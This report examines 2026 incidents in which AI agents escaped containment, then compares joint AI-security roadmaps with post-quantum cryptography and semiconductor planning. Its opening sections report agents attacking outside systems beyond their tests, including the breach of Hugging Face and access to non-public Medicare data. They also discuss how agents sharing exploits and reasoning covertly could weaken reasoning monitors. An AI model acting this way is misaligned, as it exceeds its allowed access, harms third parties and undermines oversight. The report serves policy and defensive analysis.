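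The incidents also differ in how well they support the safety reading. Anthropic's models treated the real companies as part of the exercise, and Google's testers had used a real company's name for their target, so neither case is much evidence of a model pursuing a goal that nobody set. OpenAI's case is better evidence for the safety reading.

### A position in between

In September 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to reconcile the two sides in an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they think practitioners are wrong to treat the problem as solved, because containing an agent that plans and improvises takes more than the security methods of thirty years ago, and agents are improving.

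OpenAI's monitoring software illustrates their point. It would probably have stopped the attack, so OpenAI was careless not to use it, but it is hardly a traditional precaution. It works by interpreting an agent's reasoning, so it depends on that reasoning being an accurate record of what the agent is doing. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, the software would become much less useful, while physically disconnecting a machine from the network would work as well as before.

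They want companies to spend more on control, meaning measures outside the model that limit or watch what it does. A simple formula shows how this relates to alignment:

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{limits fail} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Better alignment lowers the probability that an agent will try to get past its limits, and better control lowers the probability that those limits will fail. Halving either probability halves the risk, so the two readings are compatible as explanations. The OpenAI breach, for example, required both an attempt and a failure of the limits. Experts still disagree about which probability a company can lower more cheaply, and for how long.

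OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. But suppose that 10% of agents would otherwise try to break out, and that these measures reduce this to 0.1%. Among 1,200 agents acting independently, about the number that used the message board, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one tries. Similarly, a filter that stops 99% of attacks will eventually let one through. One agent may be enough, because these agents shared what they found. The limits therefore have to hold even if the model behaves well nearly all the time.

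The second probability is likely to rise as models improve, because a more capable agent will find weaknesses that an earlier one missed. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest in it, and they think an extra dollar does more good spent on control than on alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their judgement is plausible for the near future, given how many known precautions OpenAI had left unused, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen once companies use them all.

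### Who is responsible, and who should judge?

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied to Bengio. She objected to calling the agent reckless, because its purposes come from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. In her view, talk of what a model "wants" makes such incidents look inevitable and technical alignment research look like the main solution. If people blame the company instead, the natural remedies are to require testing before release, require companies to report incidents, and hold them liable for foreseeable harm.

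Dignum is right that word choice can shift responsibility, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI designed the training that rewarded some of the cheating, so one can believe that the model was misaligned and still hold the company responsible, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite whether the dog was badly trained or the fence was inadequate.

The case for liability is strong here for the reason Anderson gave about security in general. Only OpenAI could have made the test safer, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. The law is not yet clear on this. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

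It is also unclear who is qualified to say that a system is safe. OpenAI divided the question, working with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike on the intrusion, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour and published separately. This division of expertise makes sense, but neither part covers the most important question, which is whether a given environment will contain a given model.

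Each side doubts the other's competence. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI system, summarises interviews that the trade publication CSO Online held with security specialists. According to this summary, the specialists complain that AI companies treat cybersecurity as part of AI safety, consider themselves the experts on AI safety, and ignore people who have spent decades building isolated environments. Kapoor and Narayanan write in an October essay for AI as Normal Technology that security specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophic risks and seem unwilling to consider whether swarms of agents could disable much of the internet.

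Whoever judges these incidents will need access. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigators, and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report says otherwise.

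### What evidence would favour one reading?

METR's proposal for more thorough inquiries includes ablation tests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. If agents stopped attacking outside systems when they were no longer rewarded for cheating in training, the cause would be a particular training mistake that a company could correct. If they continued, Bengio's view that the problem is general would look much stronger. The test would be expensive for a large model, and only the developer could run it.

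A cheaper experiment would put an agent in a sealed environment and tell it plainly that one simulated server belongs to a real company and is off limits. The Anthropic and Google incidents can't show how a model behaves in that situation. If the agent attacked the server anyway, that would support the safety reading, although the agent might have worked out that the server was fake.

Security practitioners can explain the July attack by pointing out that OpenAI had asked for hacking, so behaviour outside hacking tests is also informative. AI Central reports that OpenAI agents working on research tasks tried to extract data from several institutions, and that one reached non-public files in an Australian database of Medicare statistics. Nobody had asked these agents to carry out an attack as an exercise. If independent investigators confirm the details, security practitioners will find this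 case harder to explain than the one at Hugging Face.

The security reading would gain support if companies with good isolation and monitoring stopped having serious incidents. A little evidence points this way. According to The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents*, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions in its tests too. A minister said the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". Good monitoring seems to have limited the harm there without preventing the unauthorised actions, which is roughly what we would expect if both sides are partly right.

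### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October scientists from both fields published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The Standard reported around 400 signatories when the letter appeared, and InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. The signatories include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, security researchers such as the cryptographer Dan Boneh, and Biggio, Apruzzese and Arp, who have worked for years where the two fields overlap.

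The letter declines to choose between the readings. It says that one can see the incidents as evidence for the importance of alignment, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and that both better alignment and stronger containment are necessary. Without immediate changes, the signatories expect further incidents to do far more damage to critical infrastructure. They make three recommendations:

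1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt containment that gives a high degree of assurance. At first they should disconnect such models from the internet by default, which is known as air-gapping.
2. Governments and experts from both fields should help set up an international body. It would standardise methods of alignment and containment that allow a model more access to the outside world, and keep a record of containment failures.
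3. Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Air-gapping is a sensible default for a test like ExploitGym. OpenAI had already intended its agents to work without internet access, so a software setting is evidently not enough. The recommendation also covers deployment, where it is harder to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale, and a model behind an e-mail assistant needs a connection to be useful. The letter allows for this by calling air-gapping an initial default and leaving the international body to work out alternatives, but it doesn't specify how capable a model has to be before the default applies.

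Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the proposal, said that basic measures such as isolating the test environment and reducing permissions could have prevented some of the breaches. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that he compared the proposed body to air accident investigations, which the whole industry learns from. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

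The Australian case shows why a reporting rule is needed. According to AI Central, OpenAI took three months to notify the authorities after it detected the activity. The letter's word "eventually" doesn't specify how long the public would have to wait.

LeCun did not sign the letter. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen had told Reuters the Friday before it appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. In the United States, no federal law specifically governs these models, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. The letter's call for compulsory reporting therefore faces the most resistance in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are based.

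## What have joint workshops and roadmaps proposed, and what came of them?

Several requests in the October letter had been made before. Since 2018, groups of AI and security specialists have asked for red teaming at companies, shared environments for testing AI systems, and a way to exchange reports of attacks. Red teaming is now common at the largest AI companies and reporting has improved somewhat, but the shared test environment still doesn't exist in the form the workshops proposed. It is hard to credit the workshops with much of the progress, because they seldom settled who should do the work, by when, or who would pay for it.

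Some of the resulting documents are called roadmaps, but most of these are closer to agendas, which list things that somebody ought to study or build. A roadmap, strictly speaking, is an agreed sequence of goals with owners, dates and measures of progress.

### Early requests, 2018 to 2022

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and civil-society groups. Most of the report was about people who might use AI to do harm, but it also advised AI researchers to learn from computer security and to look into red teaming, coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI, and more secure hardware. It offered these mainly as subjects for further research, so it set no company a deadline for creating a red team.

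In 2019 the US National Academies and a group of federal research agencies each held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity. The National Academies' proceedings record what the speakers said but make no recommendations, so they contain nothing for anyone to carry out. A German-American vision document followed in 2021.

The July 2022 Dagstuhl seminar had a result that is easier to trace, the paper arguing that real attackers don't compute gradients. A seminar of researchers is well suited to producing a paper because the participants can finish it themselves. They could not have opened companies' systems to outside testing, even if they agreed that it should be done.

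### Eleven recommendations from one workshop

In the same month, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held the workshop that Musser and colleagues wrote up. It brought together company staff who worked in cybersecurity or attacked AI systems for a living, academics, lawyers and government officials. The report has 17 authors, including staff of Microsoft, Nvidia, MITRE and DeepMind, and people from OpenAI and Meta also took part. Most participants supported these eleven recommendations, shortened here:

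1. Organisations that build or use AI should manage its security risks throughout a system's life.
2. Researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations should try extending existing security procedures to flaws in AI.
3. Researchers in adversarial machine learning should consult people who study bias and robustness.
4. Organisations that use AI should share information about attacks.
5. They should also make security part of every stage of development.
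6. Developers and users of high-risk systems should be open about them.
7. US agencies with authority over cybersecurity should explain how AI fits into their rules.
8. Lawmakers should leave the anti-hacking laws as they are for now.
9. Adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners should work together more closely.
10. Public funding for AI research should give more weight to security, including free tools for developers.
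11. Governments should provide test beds or make audits possible, as well as writing standards.

Each recommendation is addressed to a kind of organisation, but none has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success, so several are difficult to check. For example, researchers and practitioners who wrote one joint paper before 2023 and two afterwards would have followed the ninth recommendation, and a company could claim to have followed the fifth by sending its engineers on a course.

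The participants had good reason to be cautious, because nobody knew how large the threat was. In September 2022, MITRE's catalogue held 15 examples of attacks on AI. In only one, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, had real attackers used a standard method that researchers study. Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database about a machine-learning model, a spam filter that an attacker could copy and then evade. A budget and a deadline would have been hard to justify on this evidence. Participants also thought they did not yet understand the law well enough to propose new rules on liability.

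The workshop did better at explaining why the two fields misunderstand each other. According to Musser and colleagues, security specialists distinguish mitigating a flaw from fixing it, but machine-learning engineers generally don't, so the two groups can disagree about whether a flaw has been resolved. They also warned organisations against handing AI flaws to their existing security teams without extra training and resources.

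Several participants thought that flaws in AI sometimes resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software bugs, which explains the third recommendation. Fairness researchers had already traced many harmful failures to poor data and design choices. Some companies had also borrowed the bug bounty from security to find unfair models.

On openness, participants agreed only that people should generally know when an AI model is helping to decide something important about them, such as whether they get credit or housing. Many also wanted companies to disclose the trade-offs they had made, such as between a model's security and its accuracy. Participants disagreed about how much more companies should disclose, and many stressed that companies should not have to publish every flaw.

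The seventh recommendation resembled a 2019 executive order that had required federal agencies to document any authority they might have over AI. Many agencies had either not responded or given superficial answers. Since the workshop, agencies have issued the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. This is roughly the kind of guidance the participants wanted, but these agencies mainly advise companies and have little power to penalise them.

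Musser and colleagues' most specific recommendation was for test beds, modeled on the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a continuing voluntary test that developers can use to look for bias in their products. They proposed that the government choose a few high-risk uses of AI and build tools that vendors could use to look for security weaknesses in their own models. If vendors ran the same tests every year, officials could see whether products were getting harder to attack, which comes closer to a measure of progress than anything in the other recommendations.

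### A list of tasks for securing agents

By 2025 the focus had shifted to agents. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) reported on a workshop of company and university researchers that their three organisations had convened: the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research institute RAND and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. They wanted to do more than list concerns and to offer "an actionable roadmap".

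They divided the work into three parts. For the e-mail assistant, these would be protecting the assistant from attackers, protecting the mail and files users entrust to it, and protecting everyone else from agents built to attack them. For each part, they set out goals, explained why the usual solutions fail, and suggested tasks, each labelled as an open problem or as a need for research, engineering or communication.

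One engineering task is to design a bill of materials for AI agents, similar to the component lists used for ordinary software. It might list an agent's language model, memory, training data and permissions. If someone discovered a flaw in one component, a firm could check whether its product contained it. But the list is useful only if it identifies the version of each component. Nichols and colleagues explain that versions are hard to define for an agent, which has many connected parts and may respond differently to the same input. A roadmap would therefore need to schedule the work of defining versions before the bill of materials.

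They also proposed a reference architecture for agents, modelled on the OSI model, which network engineers use to identify which layer of a network has a problem. If both fields accepted it, a machine-learning engineer and a security engineer who disagreed could at least refer to the same part of the assistant.

Nichols and colleagues listed assumptions that capable agents would break, including that a person is always watching and that logs are reliable. They also asked for research on how to tell when agents are colluding. All three concerns proved relevant to the attack on Hugging Face about a year later.

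A company reading the list in 2025, however, would have had no particular reason to start with those tasks, because the workshop did not rank its tasks, either overall or for different groups of users. Nichols and colleagues left later meetings to decide which tasks suit governments, academics, start-ups or large AI companies, and which are critical to security but unlikely to make anyone money. Until someone decides, the tasks have no owners or budgets.

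### Ranking the tasks

Meetings then became more frequent. Researchers met at Dagstuhl in November 2025 and April 2026, and at the National Academies that same April. In May, more than a hundred researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore to update a shared agenda for AI safety. They moved the use of AI for cyberattacks to the front of the list of risks they presented to policymakers, ahead of biological threats and child safety.

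Nichols and Nevo helped supply the missing ranking in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 agenda they wrote with ten others. Most of the twelve came from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society took part through interviews and a workshop, and their scores produced two rankings, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness.

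They scored a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important task, followed by systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, and then rules for what agents may do and whom they may connect to. The rest of the top ten includes audits of AI companies, mathematical proofs of particular security properties, and two kinds of hardware protection. One is confidential computing, in which a protected area of a processor secures a model's weights and data while they are in use. The other is a tamper-proof module for storing the weights.

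The ranking for cost-effectiveness starts quite differently:

1. a public collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials
2. specifications for high-quality red teaming
3. plans for responding to incidents
4. a framework for managing the risks of agents
5. threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure on which they run
6. systems for sharing information about threats and incidents

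According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the cost-effective tasks mostly involve building basic tools that the field lacks, while the important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult research. Many of the most important tasks are also among the hardest, and no single organisation could do them all.

Sharing information ranks near the top of both lists, second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, so it is a sensible place to begin. The framework for managing agents also appears on both. The fifth item on the second list was timely because the agenda came out in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

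The rankings depend on whom the team asked. A group that included national-security specialists ranked deterring hostile states first, whereas the start-ups that Bieringer's team interviewed would probably have chosen something that affects them more directly. The group had only about 20 people, so inviting a few different ones could have changed the order.

Gekker and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest at length. Irregular sells red teaming and security assessments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for red teaming then ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and audits ranked seventh for importance. RAND told the paper's reviewers about the conflict and asked them to check whether the method could have favoured the companies involved. This is a reasonable precaution, but reviewers who see a finished paper cannot know what results different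 questions would have produced. Brundage and colleagues had already recommended red teaming in 2018 for reasons unrelated to Irregular's business, which also counts in the agenda's favour.

Gekker and colleagues do more than rank priorities. For each one, they describe projects that different organisations could take on and what each project would need to succeed, though organisations still have to agree to do them.

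### Who would pay?

The same month, the Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments, companies and charities together on international problems, tried to get researchers and funders to agree on priorities. Its *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) examines who pays for independent research where AI and cybersecurity meet. The Forum and the French AI safety centre CeSIA held a round table in Paris in February 2026 and consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. They consulted the researchers through a questionnaire, the Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026), with a deadline of 19 May.

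The paper estimates that for every $400 the world invests each year in making AI more capable, charities give about $1 to research on AI safety and security. Almost none of that money goes to work that combines AI with cybersecurity.

The ratio is rougher than it looks. The paper puts the charitable money at about 200 million dollars a year, so a ratio of 1 to 400 implies that investment in capabilities is

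$$400 \times 200 \text{ million} = 80 \text{ billion}$$

dollars a year. But the note that explains the ratio puts this investment at hundreds of billions. If it were 300 billion, the ratio would be 1 to 1,500. The comparison also omits government research budgets and whatever AI companies spend on securing their own models, so it greatly understates the total spent on safety and security. It does show that charitable money is tiny beside the industry's, on any of these figures.

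The Paris Peace Forum sees the main problem as the way money reaches researchers, rather than a shortage of it. Foundations that support AI safety mostly work separately from those that support cybersecurity, and a project that belongs to both fields may suit neither group. Researchers said that reviewers lacked the mix of expertise to judge such projects, and that some work was too applied for a research grant but too immature for an implementation grant. Research on grants in other subjects supports the general complaint, since proposals succeed less often the further they reach across disciplines.

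Slow decisions make this worse. One American funder said that it needs at least five months, in the best case, from calling for proposals to paying out the money. In early 2026, government testers estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, then over five months the length would grow by a factor of

$$2^{5/4.7} \approx 2.1$$

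By the time a researcher who applied to study the dangers of current models started work, models would therefore be able to handle tasks twice as long. Several respondents had seen their threat scenarios go out of date while they were still preparing their projects.

In their tenth recommendation, Musser and colleagues asked for more public money and urged governments to treat security as part of basic AI research when spending the large sums promised in recent American laws. Some governments have since funded work in this area. Germany opened a funding call on AI and IT security in 2024, and Canada's research council and signals-intelligence agency jointly fund publishable research on robust and secure AI.

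Much of the new public effort goes into government bodies that do their own testing of AI models. Japan's institute commissions no outside research, and Germany's new one has so far funded none. In the United States, university research on AI security depends mainly on the National Science Foundation, whose budget is under pressure. Italy earmarked up to a billion euros for AI and cybersecurity, but the money goes to companies as venture capital.

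Private funding may be more promising. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, spent 160 million dollars on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2023. It then ended the programme as planned, and no other funder filled the gap. In July 2026 the foundation announced another 100 million dollars over five years for technology and security. The first priority for the new money is to protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI.

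The Forum's main proposal is a research roadmap agreed between researchers and funders. If this works, the people who set the priorities will include some who can fund them, which the earlier workshops did not explicitly aim for. The Forum planned to revise the roadmap as the field changes. However, its subject is mainly what attackers could do with AI, so even a good roadmap might do little to help defend systems like the e-mail assistant.

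Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched the project on 8 July and promised the first results for its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November. The Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace* promised an index of AI-related cyber threats for the same meeting. Neither the roadmap nor the index seems to be public so far. This doesn't mean the project has failed, since an organisation may present results at a meeting before publishing them.

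### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | Who took part | Main requests | Owners, dates, money or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Universities, think tanks, OpenAI, civil-society groups | Red teaming, disclosure of flaws, secure hardware | Addressed to researchers and policymakers in general |
| Musser and colleagues, workshop in 2022 | Companies, academics, lawyers, US officials | Eleven recommendations, including information sharing and test beds | Names the kinds of organisation that should act, but no dates, sums or measures |
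| Nichols and colleagues, 2025 | Company and university researchers | Tasks for securing agents, and a shared test environment | Labels tasks by type, without ranking them or settling who should do them |
| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society | Deterrence, information sharing, red-teaming specifications | Ranks tasks by importance and cost-effectiveness and suggests projects |
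| Paris Peace Forum, 2026 | Researchers and funders in ten countries | A joint research roadmap and faster, more flexible funding | Involves funders and sets a date for first results |

The later attempts are more practical than the earlier ones. The 2025 tasks are more detailed than the 2018 suggestions, the July 2026 agenda ranks its tasks, and the Forum involves people with money. But each group was still deciding what work was needed, and a roadmap also needs organisations that have agreed to do it.

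### Red teaming

Red teaming is the clearest case of a request that companies met. In 2020, Kumar's group knew of only one company that did it. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the US government's testing institute has since assessed dozens of advanced models, and Japan's institute opened its red-teaming exercises to domestic security firms in January 2026.

The CSET and Stanford workshop is unlikely to have prompted the creation of AI red teams, because some of the people it invited already had jobs attacking AI systems. The 2018 report came early enough to have influenced the red teams' creation, and its authors included OpenAI staff. But AI companies soon had a stronger reason to set up red teams, since they wanted to find ways around a chatbot's safety rules before the public did. Without testimony from the people who set up the teams, nobody can say how much the report mattered.

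The request has since changed from simply having a red team to having a good one. Nichols and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few people know how to attack agents well, and that their knowledge goes out of date quickly. A company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a product after one afternoon or after three months, and a customer may have no way to tell which. This is why Gekker and colleagues want specifications, which the spread of red teaming has made more necessary.

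### Test beds

Researchers at Dagstuhl in 2012 wanted benchmarks for testing whether learning systems were secure. Musser and colleagues wanted governments to supply test beds or audit tools, and participants in the 2025 workshop repeatedly said that the lack of a standard test environment was holding back many kinds of research. They wanted something more realistic than a benchmark, which would imitate the places where agents work, such as a company's network, a phone or a power grid's control system. Any developer could use it or easily build a copy.

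Governments have built up their ability to test AI. Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in late 2023, about seven months after Musser and colleagues published their report, and other countries followed. The timing is weak evidence that the report influenced them, especially since the institutes differ from what it proposed. They mostly test the most advanced models themselves, sometimes in classified settings, whereas Musser and colleagues wanted tools that the seller of, say, a medical or hiring system could run on its own product.

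Several teams have used shared academic benchmarks such as AgentDojo to compare defences. But the Forum's paper says that shared tests of AI's cyber abilities still rely largely on stylised exercises that models soon master, and that there is no agreed standard for adequate evidence. In 2026, Zverev and colleagues built 28 websites of their own to test their defence for web agents. If another team tested a rival defence on different websites, nobody could compare the two results directly.

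A public test bed would also need a lot of computing power. A model's measured ability keeps rising as the tester spends more on running it, so a university with a small budget may underestimate how dangerous a model is. In July 2026 the European Commission announced plans for a secure testing platform for cybersecurity. It had not decided whether independent researchers would benefit or whether the money would mainly support regulators and companies.

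Companies pay for red teams to protect their own products, but a shared test bed helps competitors as much as it helps the company that builds it. This is probably the main reason the request for a shared test bed has made less progress. Musser and colleagues were therefore right to direct that request at governments.

### Shared reporting

Of the requests from the CSET and Stanford workshop, the one for shared reporting is the most likely to have had some influence, because MITRE's initiative for sharing information about AI incidents and CISA's guide to collaboration both came after it. Christina Liaghati, who co-wrote the workshop's report, worked at MITRE, and her co-author Jonathan Spring had moved to CISA by the time it appeared, so both were well placed to take the idea to their employers. But both organisations had long handled information about ordinary software flaws and might well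 have extended this work to AI without the workshop.

The new channels do not seem to have solved the problem, since people still often ask for a solution. Nichols and colleagues complained in mid-2025 that companies had little incentive and no obligation to report attacks on AI. They proposed an independent global consortium that would identify new agents, classify malicious behaviour and share its findings. A year later, sharing came second in importance in Gekker and colleagues' ranking, the researchers in Singapore wanted shared reports of serious incidents, and the October letter asked for compulsory reporting.

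In November 2026 political leaders took up part of the request when France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online. The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security* quotes him as saying everyone had committed to sharing alerts better after a serious incident, improving independent assessment of the most advanced models, and holding developers accountable. That summer's incidents probably did more than any workshop to bring this about, because they gave governments and companies an urgent reason to meet.

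Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and that the French presidency announced they had signed a common text. Developers would disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would hold non-sensitive assessment results. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, which would give the signatories an occasion to set dates.

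## What would a joint security roadmap for AI need?

Adding dates would improve the Paris text, but a date is useful only if somebody has agreed to do something specific by then. At least two technical programmes have got competing organisations to work to a common plan. NIST chose new encryption methods and is arranging to withdraw the old ones, and the semiconductor industry planned its chips together for more than twenty years. Both had an easier problem than AI security, so only some of what they did will transfer.

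### Replacing vulnerable encryption

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys over open networks and to check digital signatures. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations very fast, could break the methods in common use. According to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, no such computer seems to exist yet, but one may arrive in the coming decade.

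Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan from NIST, explain why waiting is risky. A spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the computer exists. Suppose data must stay secret for $X$ years, replacing the encryption takes $Y$ years, and the computer is $Z$ years away. An organisation has started too late if

$$X + Y > Z$$

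A hospital that must protect its records for 25 years and needs ten years to change its systems is already late if a quantum computer that can break its encryption is less than 35 years away.

In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements. It accepted 69 proposals as complete, published them, and let anyone try to break them over several rounds. In 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke two candidates that had passed the early rounds, Rainbow and SIKE. Cryptographers had good reasons to stay involved, since a winning design would protect much of the internet and breaking a rival's design would make a good paper.

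NIST published three standards in August 2024. Two are for digital signatures and rely on different mathematics, so that one can serve as a fallback if somebody breaks the other.

NIST also needed a way to describe how secure a candidate was. For attacks by ordinary computers, a method has $s$ bits of security if breaking it takes about $2^s$ operations. Going from 112 to 128 bits therefore multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Nobody can predict the speed or cost of future quantum computers well enough to give such a figure for quantum attacks, so NIST used five broad categories. Each category has a familiar older method as its reference, and a candidate belongs in the category if it is at least as hard to break as that method.

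Moody and colleagues distinguish old methods that are "deprecated", which the data's owner may keep using by accepting the risk, from those that are "disallowed". NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, summarises the draft schedule as deprecation by 2030 and complete withdrawal by 2035. NIST had earlier intended to disallow the weakest versions in 2031, but relaxed this because organisations would be moving to the new standards at that time anyway.

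Readers could challenge the draft of *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, from the start. Moody (2024) announced it on a public mailing list, and a reader questioned its dates the same day. He thought it odd that a method could be acceptable one month and disallowed a few months later.

In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) tightened the schedule for the US government's most important systems. Agencies must replace their methods of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031, as Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* explains. The deadline for keys comes first because a spy can record a message today and read it later, but nobody can use a future computer to forge a login that took place years ago.

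Each agency had 30 days to name a lead. OMB gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a plan, and told them to require the new cryptography in relevant products they buy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation* describes the order as a shift from standards and planning to implementation. Getting that far took ten years, and it is too early to know whether agencies will meet the deadlines. Moody and colleagues say full adoption of a new cryptographic standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

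### The semiconductor roadmap

No authority in the chip industry could order companies to follow a plan. In 1991 a workshop for a US government advisory committee proposed making an advanced memory chip by 2000, about one generation ahead of the forecasts. Companies generally thought this was possible but wondered whether it would be profitable. Their trade association took over the planning, and Gordon Moore of Intel chaired the work. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to agree on a plan for the next 15 years.

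The semiconductor roadmap described in *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) called for the smallest features on a chip to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, in five steps. The planners also set a target for the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon and divided it among the stages of production. They allotted 35% to lithography, which prints the circuit pattern. The target for 1995 was $3.90, so a maker of lithography equipment could work out that its stage should cost about $1.37.

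The semiconductor industry's roadmaps often left the choice of technology open. In 1994 the lithography group expected the existing optical method to last for some time and a non-optical one to replace it eventually, but it did not pick a replacement. Companies could pursue different methods as long as those methods met the same target.

Companies probably took part because they depended on each other. Nobody can sell a new printing machine if the materials it needs are not ready. The roadmap was also cheap, at about $1 million a year in an industry that expected sales of over $135 billion in 1995.

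The clearest sign that the semiconductor roadmap changed what people did came in 1993, when SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, started work on design, testing and packaging. The planners had found that these areas received too little investment compared with manufacturing. The US government also used the roadmap to help set its research priorities.

The planners revised the roadmap in 1994 with nearly 300 participants. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined, and full revisions followed in odd-numbered years until 2013. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) gives 2003 as the expected date for 0.1-micrometre features. If the editions measured features the same way, the planners had moved that target forward by four years.

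The roadmap lasted until the industry changed. Some companies began to design chips without making them, and others made chips to order. Paolo Gargini, who leads the successor programme, says this let the makers of complete electronic systems decide what chips had to do. Semiconductor Digest reports that seven teams with a broader remit replaced the 17 working groups in 2015, and that the successor programme began in 2016.

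It is hard to say how much faster chips improved because of the roadmap. Productivity had already been rising by 25% to 30% a year for nearly three decades, and the planners assumed the trend would continue. Gargini credits the 1998 edition with prompting work on a completely new transistor structure, but he, Spencer and Seidel all helped run the programmes they praise.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

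An encryption method has an exact specification, and NIST's candidates changed little while people attacked them for years, whereas the supplier of a language model may replace it several times in one year. Agencies can also replace a vulnerable encryption method with a standard one, but no comparable replacement exists for systems vulnerable to prompt injection, so an AI roadmap can't consist only of dates for adopting known solutions.

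Chip designers had no adversary trying to undo their progress, but AI developers do. A filter that stops 99% of attacks may stop far fewer once attackers know how it works. Progress in chips is also easier to see, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a chip and customers notice when a computer is faster. Customers can't easily tell which e-mail assistant is safer, so a company has less to gain from reaching a security target than a speed target.

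### What the roadmap should contain

A joint roadmap has to start with agreed threat models because they determine what is urgent. The US government could prioritize encryption over signatures because everyone agreed that the adversary was a spy. If one team tests an e-mail assistant against a stranger and another tests it against a dishonest administrator, they may reach different conclusions about its security even if they agree on all the facts.

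The goals must be measurable so that people can tell when the work is finished. NIST's categories suggest that a rough measure is good enough if people agree on the reference. For an assistant, testers could measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs and how much ordinary work the assistant still completes. Both figures are necessary because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing all requests.

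Every goal needs a date and a named owner with enough authority to meet it. OMB insists that the move to new encryption is a job for an agency's whole leadership, not only its technical chiefs. An AI product often has several makers, and each may wait for the others to act, so the roadmap should give each a separate task and put one person in charge of the result.

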